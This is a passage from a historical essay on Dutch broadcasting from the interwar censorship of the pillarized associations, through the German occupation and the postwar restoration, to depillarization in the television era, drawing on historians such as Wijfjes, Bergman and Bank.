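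Their refusal did not put VARA back on the air or change the rules. In Bergman's account, VARA lost its radicalism and became more "pragmatic", and the other associations grew more careful too. The little political journalism on the radio became less sharp and less spontaneous. A left-wing writer complained in a text at DBNL that the censors were banning things they had allowed a year earlier. They even marked individual lines of a poem for removal.

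It is harder to tell how much of VARA's change came from the Commission. According to the review of his book, Wijfjes thought censorship was crucial, alongside other factors. Within VARA, the militants who wanted to use radio for the class struggle gradually lost to people more interested in socialist culture. The socialist party was also moving towards joining the government, which it did in 1939, so VARA would probably have become somewhat more moderate anyway.

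### Groups that were left out

VARA had a fifth of the airtime, but some groups to its left never got any. In 1929 the Nationaal Arbeids-Secretariaat, a revolutionary trade union federation, founded a broadcasting association, the ROVA. De Winter (2004), in *De Radio Omroep-Vereeniging voor Arbeiders (ROVA)*, concludes that the religious politicians who governed the country blocked the ROVA. Bergman, quoting the same study, adds that the revolutionary socialists had "scrupulously adhered to the formal requirements" for a licence.

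If so, something other than the licence conditions kept them out. ROVA had grown out of a group in the population, much as the KRO and the NCRV had, but this group was small and revolutionary and had no allies in the cabinet. After the mutiny, the government kept all the voices it considered extremist off the radio. The revolutionary socialists' party eventually set up an illegal transmitter, the Rode Omroep ("red broadcaster"). *'Heel Rotterdam kon het horen!'* (de Winter, 1999) reconstructs the station's history from interviews with former members. The title dates the station to 1939 and includes the claim that all Rotterdam could hear it.

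The freethinkers got a place on the air but later lost it. Their association, the Vrijdenkers Radio Omroep (VRO), was founded in July 1928 and drew most of its members from De Dageraad, a society that rejected all religious dogma. The minister had the VRO's first broadcast, in 1929, stopped halfway through because of remarks about Mussolini. The Commission later cut parts of Jan Hoving's talks against antisemitism and parts of a programme by Bart de Ligt on religion and atheism.

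The VRO only had a provisional licence. Other small broadcasters eventually received a permanent one, but the freethinkers' record of cuts and refusals counted against them, as DBNL's *Zendmachtiging VRO ingetrokken* explains. In November 1936 De Wilde withdrew the licence from 1 January, on the grounds that an association working for the destruction of religion had no right to be heard on the radio (quoted by offshoreradio.info). Catholic and Protestant members of parliament applauded, while socialists and liberals had doubts. The freethinkers did not get their own airtime again until October 1967, and then only fifteen minutes a month.

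De Wilde treated VARA and the VRO very differently. VARA lost one day and kept its licence, even though the prime minister had threatened to take all its hours, while the VRO lost everything. The most likely explanation is size. VARA had tens of thousands of members and a large party behind it, and closing it would have cast doubt on the principle on which the KRO and the NCRV depended. The VRO had no such protection. Dividing airtime protected the pillars, but a small minority without a pillar had to rely on the minister's goodwill.

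The communists outnumbered the freethinkers and sat in parliament, but that did not secure them airtime either. Party election broadcasts began in 1925, when the HDO, AVRO's predecessor, transmitted an election speech. In the 1929 campaign, the Radio Council drew lots to give small parties a chance at airtime. But by 1937 the government had suspended political broadcasts because of international tensions, according to offshoreradio.info (2023). After the war, most parties could address voters again, but the government did not allow the communists to do so on radio or television until 1965.

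Bergman compares this with a case from the mid-1950s. The government had decided to give election airtime to the NOU, an extreme-right party, and people protested at the double standard. It then turned out that one NOU candidate had collaborated with the Germans and had lost the right to stand for office, and the government used this as a formal reason to keep the NOU off the air as well.

### The Dutch Nazi party

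The Nationaal-Socialistische Beweging (NSB) also had no broadcasting association. Sugiura writes that its political intentions would have attracted strict scrutiny and that anything the censors passed would have received only a short slot. The government distrusted the party and forbade civil servants to belong to it in December 1933, as DBNL's *Ambtenarenverbod NSB* records. Left-wing organisations had faced a similar ban earlier that year.

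Censorship protected the NSB as well as restraining it. From 1934 the Commission cracked down on criticism and mockery of political parties because the NSB had begun to attack the main ones, but the same rule covered criticism of the NSB. The government's fear of provoking Germany also limited attacks on fascism in general. Sugiura concludes that Dutch radio carried no criticism of fascism at all. This is probably too strong, since the Commission cut only parts of Hoving's talks on antisemitism. But treating all party polemics alike made it hard for broadcasters to warn listeners about the one party that wanted to abolish the system.

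The NSB had no station of its own, so in 1935 it tried to win seats for its supporters on the boards of AVRO's local branches in order to influence the programmes, according to Wijfjes's *Willem Vogt, de AVRO en de Duitse bezetting*, a 2025 report for the municipality of Hilversum. AVRO was probably the most promising target because its membership was open to people of any conviction, and many NSB members shared Vogt's dislike of dividing radio among parties. Vogt wrote in AVRO's programme guide that the association did not want to be identified with any single party. The attempt failed, and AVRO quickly changed its statutes to prevent another.

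AVRO was slower to act against a popular presenter. L. C. W. Ekering, a Protestant minister who had led its morning devotions since 1928, joined the NSB in 1936. AVRO kept him on because he left politics out of his programme. In December 1938 the South Holland district proposed a motion against him but withdrew it after the board declared that AVRO wished to remain neutral. Members in Utrecht complained a month later. In June 1939 Ekering won a seat on the Amsterdam city council for the NSB, whose group openly provoked the Jewish aldermen. AVRO dismissed him on 1 September, but he told the public he had left voluntarily.

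### Leaders and members

Besides the state, the leaders of each pillar also had power. Bergman writes that the people who ran a pillar's political party often also directed the pillar's main media. Journalists deferred to these leaders, partly under pressure and partly because they shared the leaders' beliefs. The leaders told their followers little about their talks with other pillars, and relied on their own pillar's media to persuade them to accept the resulting compromises. They also discouraged ordinary members of different pillars from mixing.

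On this view, secrecy was part of how power-sharing worked. The leaders Lijphart describes could make concessions because their supporters did not follow the bargaining closely. An aggressive reporter at the KRO or VARA would have made the next compromise harder to reach.

Staffing also tied the associations to their pillars. Wijfjes notes that the KRO, the NCRV and VARA preferred to recruit from their own communities and made exceptions mainly for popular musicians and actors. The KRO became stricter over time about keeping its staff Catholic.

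AVRO had no party or church above it, and on paper it had an elaborate internal democracy. Eleven regional boards supplied and supervised a general board. A six-member executive reported to the general board once a year and met every week with the director, Willem Vogt, who dominated in practice. When the radio reporter Gustav Czopp published a book in 1939 mocking the shallowness of radio programmes, Vogt dismissed him, citing his mentality and lack of discipline. A few months later, AVRO's guide refused to print Czopp's name beside a lecture he was giving for another broadcaster.

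AVRO's members had some power. Their complaints contributed to Ekering's dismissal, although the board took nine months to act. When the board tried to remove Vogt in 1949, pressure from members saved his job for a time, but he left for good in 1952. These protests were about individuals, though, and it would be much harder to show that members ever decided what kind of programmes AVRO should make.

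A 1961 essay at DBNL described the associations as essentially democratic, with indirect elections through which members could influence the boards, though most members were happy to leave everything to those boards. According to the essay, people had taken a real interest in their association's fortunes before the war, when the associations had to fight for their place on the air. That seems plausible, since tens of thousands of people paid voluntarily and AVRO could bring well over a hundred thousand to The Hague. But members could be enthusiastic about an association without controlling it, and the leaders generally decided which causes members rallied behind.

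### Bergman and the other historians

Bergman calls Dutch media in this period "authoritarian and top-down". The description is part of his "radical" history of the Dutch media, a term the British media historian James Curran uses for histories in which the media serve the powerful and marginalize other voices, especially those on the left. The usual alternative in Curran's scheme is a "liberal" history (unrelated to the liberal pillar), which describes how journalists freed themselves from parties and became independent professionals.

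Bergman and the liberal historians largely agree about the 1930s, and both dismiss the journalism of the pillars as obedient. They mainly disagree about what came afterwards. Bergman thinks commercial pressure and reliance on official sources replaced deference to party leaders.

According to Bergman, the journalism historian Marcel Broersma thinks such histories of the pillar period exaggerate how obediently journalists followed politicians, and judge those journalists by later professional standards. A commentator at a Catholic or socialist outlet who explained events through beliefs he shared with his audience may have been doing what both he and they thought journalism was for. Bergman accepts part of this criticism.

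The evidence from radio supports Broersma to some extent. The associations did not simply do as they were told, since the Commission found a thousand programmes to cut and the NCRV refused to accept VARA's hours. But an association could defy the state and still obey its own party. VARA's defiance of a conservative government is little evidence that it would have criticised the socialist leadership.

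The media scholar Jo Bardoel, whom Bergman quotes, takes the favourable view. He argued in 2003 that because social movements could broadcast for themselves, Dutch programmes were more varied, and citizens more involved in them, than almost anywhere else. Bardoel knew about the censorship, as he co-wrote the 1975 book from which Bergman takes the figures on banned programmes.

Bardoel and Bergman are partly answering different questions. Bardoel asks which groups had their own broadcaster, and the Netherlands did unusually well on that measure. Socialists in opposition, for example, had their own studio, staff and income. Bergman asks who could speak freely and who had no place at all. He also cites the media scholars Daniel Hallin and Paolo Mancini, who noticed that British and American critics tend to admire this kind of organised pluralism from a distance. Scandinavian researchers, who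 lived with a similar system, were more likely to see it as control by established elites.

Bergman's account is convincing on exclusion and censorship, where he gives specific cases and figures. It is less convincing on how much the leaders controlled what people heard and read. He reports that newspapers belonging to no pillar had about half of total circulation between the wars. Catholics could also listen to VARA, even if their priest advised against it.

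The division of airtime prevented any single owner or party from taking over radio. The religious parties had a majority in parliament, and one of their ministers spoke openly of state broadcasting, but VARA still had its share of the airtime in 1940. The established associations could still act together against outsiders. Wijfjes mentions that they secured a joint monopoly on publishing detailed programme listings, which annoyed the newspapers.

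A single agency, the ANP, which newspaper publishers had founded in 1934, supplied the radio news, so dividing airtime among the pillars did not give the country several independent sources of news. All the pillars watched the ANP for bias, so it gave them roughly equal attention and kept its tone neutral. According to Bergman, this made it rely heavily on official sources, and it submitted willingly to censorship.

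The most serious weakness was that the Commission still held a veto over every association, even though the airtime was divided among them. After the invasion of 1940, Sugiura writes, the Germans made good use of the censorship system they found.

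## What happened to the broadcasters under German occupation, and why did they return?

Germany invaded the Netherlands on 10 May 1940, and the Dutch army surrendered within five days. The associations went on broadcasting under German supervision for another ten months. On 12 March 1941 the occupiers dissolved them, seized their property and replaced them with a single Nazi-controlled broadcaster. The same associations had their licences back six years later.

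### Ten months under supervision

During the fighting, Dutch army engineers blew up the transmitter at Hilversum. On 15 May a German radio unit arrived at AVRO's studio. Its leader, Ernst Freudenberg, had worked for German state radio and had been preparing the takeover since March. Wijfjes explains that Freudenberg began with AVRO because it had the largest following and the best equipment. The unit brought two weeks of Dutch broadcasts on gramophone records, in case the associations refused to make new ones.

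AVRO was back on the air that evening, over the only transmitter available. Freudenberg's terms seemed mild. The associations could broadcast what they liked as long as it did not attack Germany, Hitler or the German army, and a German office, the Rundfunkbetreuungsstelle (RBS), would check programmes in advance. AVRO could even end the day with the national anthem. On 17 May Freudenberg met the leaders of all the associations and assured them that Germany did not regard national socialism as an export product. The associations could continue to divide the remaining airtime among themselves.

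He also agreed to keep the Dutch Nazi party, the NSB, off the air. Its leader, Anton Mussert, had telephoned the studio on 15 May and asked to address the nation, but AVRO refused. Freudenberg did not want listeners to hear from a party that most of them hated. According to van der Logt (2008), in *Het theater van de nieuwe orde*, a study of Dutch Nazi drama, the NSB founded its own "national broadcaster" on 22 June. One of the broadcaster's two leaders was Ekering, the minister whom AVRO had dismissed the year before. The RBS gave it no airtime.

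The Germans were much stricter about news. Immediately after the surrender, they took control of the ANP, the agency that supplied the radio bulletins. On 16 May a German embassy official ordered the agency to dismiss its 23 Jewish employees, and an NSB supporter soon became editor-in-chief. Catholics, Protestants and socialists still had their own programmes, but they all heard the same German-approved news.

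The associations' most urgent worry was money. The loss of a transmitter had halved their airtime, and members might stop contributing and cancel their programme guides if there was little to hear. The NCRV decided to wait. The KRO dismissed its whole staff, managers included, with three months' pay. VARA cut salaries by 10 per cent for the lowest paid and by up to half for the highest. AVRO cancelled contracts with freelancers, several of them Jewish, and historians have argued about its reasons.

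### AVRO's dismissals

Loe de Jong, who wrote the standard history of the Netherlands in the war, said in 1972 that AVRO's director, Willem Vogt, had dismissed all nine of its Jewish employees without compensation. Two years later the journalist Dick Verkijk listed the dismissals under "antisemitic measures" in a book on wartime radio. A television documentary repeated the charge in 2024. The municipality of Hilversum, which had entered Vogt's name in its book of honour in 1957, then commissioned Wijfjes to investigate.

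Wijfjes identified 22 people at AVRO whom the Germans would have classed as Jewish, half-Jewish or Jewish by marriage. On 21 May 1940, after consulting AVRO's executive, Vogt announced the end of 17 freelance contracts. Seven of the freelancers were Jewish, among them the sports commentator Han Hollander, the children's choir leader Jacob Hamel and the conductor Albert van Raalte. Two of the other ten had asked to leave because they would not work under German supervision. The remaining 15 people on Wijfjes's list stayed, at least ten of them in permanent jobs.

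Wijfjes concludes that the archives do not support antisemitism as the motive. He thinks Vogt acted mainly to keep AVRO going and protect its permanent staff, though German pressure may have contributed. He still calls the decision harsh. Most of the freelancers had worked for AVRO for more than ten years, and AVRO could have afforded to compensate them from its own capital of 2.5 million guilders.

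He acknowledges that the evidence is weak. AVRO's board minutes and staff records from those weeks have disappeared, so most of what remains is testimony from after the war, when Vogt's career was at stake. Freudenberg told investigators that he had given a written order to remove Jewish staff. His assistant, Eberhard Taubert, denied there had been one, and VARA's detailed notes of the meetings do not mention one. Vogt collected statements in his favour from four Jewish musicians, who might have needed AVRO for future work. Van Raalte signed a friendly statement in early 1945, but later said he had felt he was dismissed because he was a Jew.

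Vogt's own explanation also casts doubt on Wijfjes's conclusion that the measure was not aimed at Jews. Vogt said that, besides the shortage of airtime, he had wanted to take well-known Jewish performers "out of the danger zone", because Nazi media had been attacking AVRO as a Jewish stronghold. If so, he chose at least some people because they were Jewish, even if he meant to protect them. Wijfjes notes that the measure also affected others and spared most of AVRO's Jewish staff, but Jews made up just under a tenth of the staff and seven of the 17 freelancers.

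Wijfjes reports that five of the eight non-Jewish freelancers whom AVRO had dropped were broadcasting for it again by the end of July. Of the seven Jewish freelancers, he mentions only two who returned before AVRO closed: the singer Jetty Cantor, who performed anonymously, and the violinist Nicolas Roth, who played once in August. This suggests that Jewish freelancers found it harder to return once there was more airtime. It does not settle what Vogt was thinking, because German pressure, fear for AVRO's future, concern for the performers' safety and prejudice could each have produced this result.

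Hollander and Hamel were deported with their wives on the same train to Sobibor in July 1943, and the Germans murdered them there.

AVRO had more Jewish staff than any other association. The KRO lost most of its Jewish musicians between 1933 and 1939, under pressure from board members who wanted it purely Catholic. Dividing radio among communities had let each one decide who belonged, and Jewish musicians without a pillar depended mainly on AVRO and VARA for work.

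### The merger

Authorities in Berlin decided on 24 October 1940 to abolish the associations. Their chairmen learned of it on 28 November and the public on 12 December, according to van der Logt. Antoine Dubois, the director of Nozema, the company that ran the transmitters, was appointed to carry out the merger.

Dubois had long been irritated that the associations pursued their own interests. His assistant, A. A. M. Enserinck, had been secretary of the Radio Council and hated the fragmentation of Dutch radio. Both had argued at Nozema's board meetings for a national broadcaster. Wijfjes writes that both had a reputation as opponents of Nazism.

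Vogt also wanted a national broadcaster and tried unsuccessfully to become its head in late 1940. Verkijk saw this as collaboration. Freudenberg, questioned in Berlin in 1947, said Vogt had been the right man to lead the merger because of his experience, not because he sided politically with the Germans. He said Vogt was reserved and cooperated only when asked. Neither Freudenberg nor Vogt was a neutral witness, but Wijfjes describes Vogt's frustration at losing the fight for a national broadcaster as close to an obsession, which could explain his ambition in 1940 without Nazi sympathies.

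The occupiers could draw on capable people who did not share their ideology but had lost the domestic argument over how to organise radio, which may be the more useful warning for anyone designing a divided system. Dubois, for one, thought he could set limits. He was to become director-general, but demanded that the new broadcaster respect freedom of religion and make no propaganda for Nazism or against the royal family and the Jews. The Germans refused, and an NSB member, W. A. Herweijer, took the job on 1 May 1941. Dubois stayed on to wind up the associations.

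By then the Germans had already changed what listeners heard. On Sunday 16 February 1941, while the associations still formally existed, at least nine programmes contained propaganda. The decree of 12 March completed this change. The new broadcaster, De Nederlandsche Omroep, kept familiar voices on the air so that listeners would notice as little as possible. Van der Logt adds that it copied the associations' pre-war habit of mixing their message with entertainment.

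Most of the staff accepted the transfer. About a thousand people worked for the associations, and Wijfjes estimates that only about a hundred asked for the compensation available to those with conscientious objections. On the archbishop's advice, the KRO's board told its announcers and reporters not to transfer, but Wijfjes knows of none who obeyed. The compensation was generous. It began with several months on full pay, and those with more than five years' service then received 70 per cent for four or five years and smaller amounts after that. Refusal would therefore not have ruined most people, though they may have doubted that the Germans would keep paying.

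Jewish staff could not choose to join the new broadcaster, because everyone who joined had to sign a declaration of "Aryan" descent. They could claim the same compensation. The new broadcaster took over the radio orchestras whole, including 15 Jewish musicians, and dismissed those musicians that summer on German orders.

### What made the takeover possible

The main cause was military force, which no division of airtime could have stopped. The other causes help explain why the associations resisted the Germans so little.

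The transmitters gave the occupiers a single point of control. The KRO and the NCRV no longer had their own station, only a minority share in Nozema, and for some weeks only one transmitter worked. An association that defied the Germans would have gone off the air, and its members might have stopped paying.

Pre-war censorship had also prepared the associations for German control. Wijfjes writes that they found it not too bad at first, because they were used to the Radio Control Commission, which had already banned criticism of Hitler and Mussolini. The Dutch censorship system continued for a while under the occupation. According to *Emotionele prikkels*, a review of Wijfjes's earlier book, the last talk that Dutch officials approved was by a VARA board member, in January 1941.

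The associations' compliance seems to have mattered more than their rivalry. They reacted separately to the loss of airtime, and Vogt hoped to gain from a merger, but they still negotiated with Freudenberg together. JTA's *Journalist Accuses Dutch Radio Networks of Collaboration with Nazis During War* reports Verkijk's view that most of the networks and their employees cooperated willingly. Wijfjes gives more weight to the confusion of May 1940 and the wish to save jobs. His account fits the first weeks better, when nobody knew how long the occupation would last or what it would bring, but it is harder to apply to those who joined a Nazi broadcaster in the spring of 1941.

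### Would a single broadcaster have fallen sooner?

The associations survived for as long as it suited the occupiers, so the fact that they lasted ten months does not show that they resisted for that long. Van der Logt describes the period up to mid-1941 as one in which the Germans tried to win the Dutch over with promises. A gentle approach to radio was part of that policy.

The Germans took over the ANP, a single national organisation, at once by dismissing its Jewish staff and replacing its editor, while the associations kept some control over their programmes for much longer. This may be because several organisations are harder to capture than one, but the Germans also cared more about news than about programmes such as organ recitals, and once they controlled the bulletins they had less need to hurry with the rest.

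A better test would compare the Netherlands with occupied countries that had one national broadcaster. Norway is probably the closest match, because it had a state broadcaster and, like the Netherlands, a civilian German commissioner. Belgium also had a single broadcasting institute, but the country was under a German military government. A historian would need to know how long each broadcaster kept control of its own programmes, how much propaganda it carried in the meantime, and how many of its staff refused to continue. But the countries differed in so many other ways that two or three cases could only suggest an answer.

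Without that comparison, the claim that the divided system held out longer is unproven. There is better evidence that it was hard to abolish permanently. The associations had members, leaders and allies outside radio, and the Germans could seize their studios without destroying those ties. *Het Nederlandse omroepwezen in hoofdtrekken geschetst* describes how board members stayed in secret contact during the occupation. In 1942 a committee of prominent politicians from all the main parties began planning for the country's recovery and asked the broadcasters what they wanted, and the broadcasters said they wanted their old rights back.

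On 15 May 1944, during the occupation, AVRO, the KRO, the NCRV and VARA formed a federation to defend their common interests. The VPRO stayed out because the other four would not accept a national broadcaster.

### The purge

The government in exile dismissed the entire staff of De Nederlandsche Omroep on 17 September 1944, and the associations' staff on 5 May 1945, as the Germans surrendered in the Netherlands. The dates come from the Nationaal Archief's *Inventaris van de archieven van de Commissie voor de Zuivering* (1999), a guide to the files of the commission that then judged the radio staff.

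The commission and its appeal body examined 741 people. They cleared 341 and penalised the other 400 or so, with anything from a reprimand to a lifelong ban on broadcasting. About 150 of those penalised fell under a general rule that suspended anyone who had spoken on the air or otherwise represented the broadcaster in public after 1 April 1941. The suspension ran from 5 May to 5 October 1945, so it had expired when the commission's three subcommittees began work. The appeal body reconsidered 23 cases and overturned the decision in 17.

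These figures partly support Verkijk's complaint, reported by JTA, that the purge removed only the most blatant Nazi sympathisers. More than half of those examined received some penalty, which is more than he implies, but many of the penalties were light. The commission dealt only with permanent staff, while other bodies judged performers and board members.

Vogt went through three inquiries. The first found him unfit to lead a broadcaster. After he objected, a second commission was set up, which thought he deserved a reprimand but could stay on. The third, a criminal investigation, ended in March 1948 without a prosecution. Wijfjes says Vogt's opponents in the broadcasting dispute instigated it. Supporters of a national broadcaster used his conduct in May 1940 against him, and he dismissed their charges as a plot. This is one reason Wijfjes treats the testimony from these inquiries with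 caution.

### The plan for a Dutch BBC

For a time after the liberation, it looked as though the associations might not return. A new station, Herrijzend Nederland ("the Netherlands rising again"), had started in Eindhoven, in the liberated south, on 3 October 1944 under the Allied-backed Dutch military administration. After the German surrender, it became in effect a state broadcaster for the whole country.

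Willem Schermerhorn, who became prime minister in June 1945, wanted to build something permanent on this basis. He and his minister Gerardus van der Leeuw had the BBC in mind as a model. The broadcasting historian Ad van Liempt, in a talk printed in the media history magazine Recorder (2024), says Schermerhorn thought the associations had forfeited their right to return by continuing to work under the Germans. Van Liempt says they did so for more than a year, but it was ten months.

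In a radio speech on 27 July 1945, Schermerhorn said that a national broadcaster should fairly represent every religious and social current in the country. He asked whether the old associations were still the best channel for them. Supporters of the plan argued that the war had brought the Dutch closer together. In the camps where the Germans held prominent citizens hostage, for example, Catholics, Protestants and socialists had talked at length about a less divided country.

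The associations had helped to make German control of radio look normal, so the claim that they had forfeited their rights had some force. But much of the Dutch civil service had also kept working under the occupation, and nobody proposed to abolish the ministries for good. The government could punish individuals and still restore the organisations. The associations also had a straightforward legal claim to the studios and equipment that the Germans had taken from them. If the government had kept this property for a national broadcaster, it would have benefited from a Nazi confiscation.

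The broadcasters also had strong allies. The KRO called on the bishops, and the socialist newspaper *Het Vrije Volk* supported VARA. Van der Leeuw gave way, though he complained in a speech that every association wanted to provide everything itself, from the sermon and the mass to lunchtime music and gymnastics.

The compromise was a temporary foundation, Radio Nederland in den Overgangstijd ("Radio Netherlands in the transition period"), whose board included representatives of the associations, other social groups and the government. It took over from Herrijzend Nederland on 20 January 1946. The associations prepared programmes, but the foundation had the final say. On the first day Vogt, who was still under investigation, slipped past an announcer to the microphone and praised AVRO without giving his name. Listeners recognised his voice, and members of parliament demanded an explanation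 from the minister.

### What came back in 1947

The foundation closed in February 1947, and the pre-war broadcasters regained their licences on 1 March. The Nationaal Archief's guide calls this an almost complete defeat for the supporters of a national broadcaster. They lost the dispute over programmes, but the pre-war broadcasters did not recover all their old independence.

Early in 1947 the associations founded the Nederlandse Radio Unie, or Radio Union, to manage their pooled studios, equipment, music libraries, record collections and laboratories. The sketch of Dutch broadcasting from the 1970s describes this cooperation as voluntary, but Hemels writes that the government pressed them into it. The Union also ran the orchestras, and the associations' chairmen took turns leading it. Each association still made its own programmes.

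The Union also made a joint programme, which filled about 8 per cent of airtime. After years of talk about national unity, this was only about half the share the Airtime Decree had planned for a general programme. Hemels calls it "joint" rather than "general" because it belonged to the associations together. The churches also received some airtime of their own.

The largest change was financial. Dutch officials had prepared a radio licence fee before the war, and the occupiers introduced it in January 1941. The government kept the fee after the liberation, so the associations had a steadier income and no longer depended entirely on their members and programme guides. The fee also gave ministers a new financial hold over the associations, which a government commissioner now supervised.

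It is less certain whether listeners had wanted the associations back. According to Hemels's figures, AVRO, the KRO, the NCRV and VARA together had 593,000 members in 1939 but only 373,000 in 1947. AVRO's membership fell from 197,000 to 86,000, leaving it smaller than the NCRV and VARA. The restoration was therefore mostly the work of leaders who had kept their organisations and alliances together. But many listeners soon joined, and by 1950 the four associations had just over a million members.

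## Why did the pillars lose their hold on listeners and viewers?

Between 1950 and 1965, the combined membership of the associations AVRO, the KRO, the NCRV and VARA nearly doubled, to 1.9 million. But the communities behind them were already loosening. Catholics were arguing in public about what their church should change, and the 1967 election was the first to break the pillars' usual voting pattern, as the historian Jan Bank noted in *Televisie in de jaren zestig*. The Dutch call this *ontzuiling*, or depillarization, a word that entered the best-known Dutch dictionary only in 1976, according to the historian Peter van Dam's *Een wankel vertoog* (2011).

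### Churches, prosperity and leaders

One explanation is that people stopped going to church. A Catholic who no longer went to mass had less reason to want a Catholic union or broadcaster. If this was the main cause, the religious pillars should have weakened as the churches emptied, and the socialist pillar should have changed much less.

Falling church attendance may explain much of what later happened to the Catholic and Protestant pillars, but it cannot explain why the socialist one weakened earlier. As van Dam describes, the socialists' Labour Party, founded in 1946, deliberately brought several religious and political traditions together. Its supporters then dismantled some of the separate socialist organisations, and the ties between VARA, the socialist newspaper and the socialist unions loosened. In 1959 the sociologist Jakob Kruijt thought there was hardly a socialist pillar left.

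The historian Hans Righart put more weight on prosperity. Cars, free time and consumer goods changed millions of lives within a few years, and he thought people then threw off the pillars because they found them confining. If he was right, ties should have loosened in every pillar, and also in other countries that were getting richer. This fits West Germany, where Catholic organisations also lost their strong position in the 1960s because fewer young Catholics joined and older members began to doubt whether the organisations still had a purpose.

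Education is another explanation, alongside prosperity. Bank borrowed the idea of a "secondary elite" from the sociologist J. E. Ellemers. These were young people from the expanding universities and professional schools who worked in the lower and middle ranks of higher education, the ministries and the media. They felt that the established leaders were holding them back, and found that people their age in other pillars' institutions felt the same. If Ellemers was right, the sharpest disagreements of the 1960s should have been between generations within each pillar.

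Other scholars start their explanation with the religious leaders. The sociologist Jan Thurlings argued in 1971 that Catholics had built their pillar to defend themselves. By the end of the 1950s, he argued, they had reached a balance of power with everyone else and no longer needed that defence. *Een stille revolutie*, a book on Dutch culture in the 1950s, summarises this view. New theology also weakened the pillar, which Thurlings thought was unsteady because of instability in the Catholic church itself.

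On this account, the change should have begun among clergy and officials, and there is good evidence that it did. Van Dam describes younger priests in the early 1950s who wanted to leave more to the individual Catholic's conscience, which an older group opposed. The argument became public after Pope John XXIII announced the Second Vatican Council in 1959. In the late 1960s the leaders of the Catholic union federation decided that Catholic workers should no longer organise separately, and in 1976 the federation merged with its socialist counterpart. Among Protestants, the leaders of the Dutch Reformed Church had been looking for ways to make it a church for the whole people since the 1940s.

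### One channel and five broadcasters

The last explanation is that television, unlike prewar radio, did not let families choose a station filled almost entirely by religious broadcasters. Before the war, a Catholic family could leave its radio tuned to Huizen, where the KRO and the NCRV had nearly all the hours, and hear almost only Catholics and Protestants.

The associations were not eager to pay for television, but they feared that supporters of a national broadcaster would get it if they refused. In 1951 they set up a joint foundation, the Nederlandse Televisie Stichting (NTS), to provide technical facilities. The associations took turns making programmes under their own names, as Hemels describes. In late 1952 a majority of the government's Television Council recommended a single programme staff. The large associations objected, and in March 1955 the lower house let them keep their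 separate staffs. The newspaper *Het Parool* called it a victory for the religious parties.

Winning a place on television put all the associations' programmes in front of the same audience. The Netherlands had only one channel until 1 October 1964, so when VARA, the socialist association, was on air, a Catholic family could watch it or switch off. A set cost about 750 guilders in 1952, and people who had spent that much wanted to use it.

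Herman Wigbold gave the best-known version of this argument in a 1979 book chapter. He had joined VARA from a newspaper in 1961 to build up its current affairs programme, so he was describing a change he had helped to make. He argued that television exposed people to views their pillars had kept from them, and that they had no second channel to switch to. Catholics found out that socialists were not the dangerous atheists they had been warned about. He also thought it mattered that television journalists stopped deferring to pillar leaders. An encyclopedia entry, museum.tv's *The Netherlands*, attributes to the media scholar De Goede a shorter version, that everybody watched everything available.

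The main difficulty is timing. In 1956 the Dutch had only 26,000 registered television sets, and until that year the associations broadcast three hours a week. By 1960 there were 585,000 sets, in a fifth of living rooms. Bank's figures first show television in more than half of households on 1 January 1964, nine months before the second channel opened. So only about a fifth of households can have had single-channel television at home for four years or more, and many never had it at all.

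More people watched television than owned a set, because they watched in cafés and at neighbours' houses. But Luykx and Slot (1997), in *Een stille revolutie*, warn against overrating television's importance in the 1950s. Until 1958, large parts of the north, east and south could not receive the programmes. Comparing regions might show whether television weakened the pillars' hold. If it did, people in the west and centre should have drifted away somewhat earlier than people of the same religion elsewhere. There were so few sets before 1958, however, that the difference might be too small to detect.

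It is also doubtful that people saw much of one another's thinking. The associations had agreed to make programmes "acceptable to all", and they broadcast plays, party games and demonstrations of pottery and flower arranging. The programmes that Canon van Nederland's *Television* cites as attracting viewers across the pillars were similarly harmless, such as the NCRV's *Swiebertje* from 1955 and VARA's *Pipo de Clown* from 1958.

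Wigbold's argument can still hold despite this, because a Catholic child who loved *Pipo de Clown* might well have been less afraid of VARA, the socialist broadcaster, even if the show taught the child nothing about socialism.

### Had listeners been loyal before television?

Bank objected that people who credit the single television channel with weakening the pillars assume radio listeners had kept to their own association. He found nothing in the post-war surveys to show that they had, and he thought listeners were used to a variety of broadcasters long before they bought a television.

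Nobody can check this for the 1930s, because the first Dutch listener surveys came out in the early 1950s. The most important dates from April 1953, when the national statistics office interviewed about 1,800 adults for the education ministry, which wanted to know what radio meant to people before it decided on television. CBS's *What did we listen to on the radio in 1953?* (2022) gives the main results:

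| Type of programme | Average audience, April 1953 |
|---|---|
| Variety shows | about 2.75 million |
| News | 1.3 million |
| Radio plays | 1 million |
| Mixed light music | 1 million |
| Religious programmes | 350,000 |
| Serious music | 140,000 |

The variety shows came from the KRO, VARA and AVRO, and to reach audiences that large, each probably drew listeners from outside its own pillar. The KRO had 439,000 members in 1955. Three adult listeners per member would have made 1.3 million, less than half the average audience for a variety show. This is only a rough indication, because many Catholics were not members and CBS gives no figures for single programmes, but it is consistent with Bank's reading.

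Measuring loyalty requires knowing both the listener's religion and the broadcaster of each programme. CBS breaks the audience down by occupation. Its figures show that farmers were more likely than others to hear religious programmes and that every occupational group liked variety, but not what percentage of Catholics listened mainly to the KRO.

The survey also covered how people listened. Families usually chose the evening's programmes together, and often had the radio on without paying much attention. One interviewer who talked to a group of workers was struck by how little radio meant to them for religious or political education. The sociologist Klaas van Dijk, who studied listening in Groningen around the same time, called the radio in the living room an "acoustic ornament". Some listeners left the Dutch associations altogether. According to offshoreradio.info, the early surveys were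 meant to find out how many people regularly tuned in to Brussels, the BBC or the American forces' station.

In a pastoral letter of 1954, the Catholic bishops told Catholics not to listen to VARA regularly, so they evidently thought that more than a few did. Bank thought the bishops had little to worry about. The state had stopped censoring programmes in advance after the war, but the associations had promised to broadcast nothing that undermined religion, morality or authority.

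Television surveys give the single-channel argument better support. In 1957, one in ten people in households with a set watched practically everything, and among women the share was one in five. In the early 1960s, 87 per cent of the television audience watched on an average weekday evening, and about a third of set owners watched every programme once they had started watching.

People who watch like this will see programmes they would not have chosen. *Cijfers over radio en televisie*, a comment on the official survey of autumn 1960, reports that 20 per cent of the television audience watched religious programmes, the lowest figure for any type of programme, and 53 per cent watched the news, the highest. The most popular type of television programme therefore drew less than three times as many people as religious programmes. On the radio in 1953, variety shows had drawn nearly eight times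 as many. The two surveys did not measure quite the same things, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a single channel kept people watching programmes that radio listeners avoided.

Bank is probably right that television did not introduce Catholics to VARA, but it may have exposed them to much more of VARA's programming.

### A satire about television

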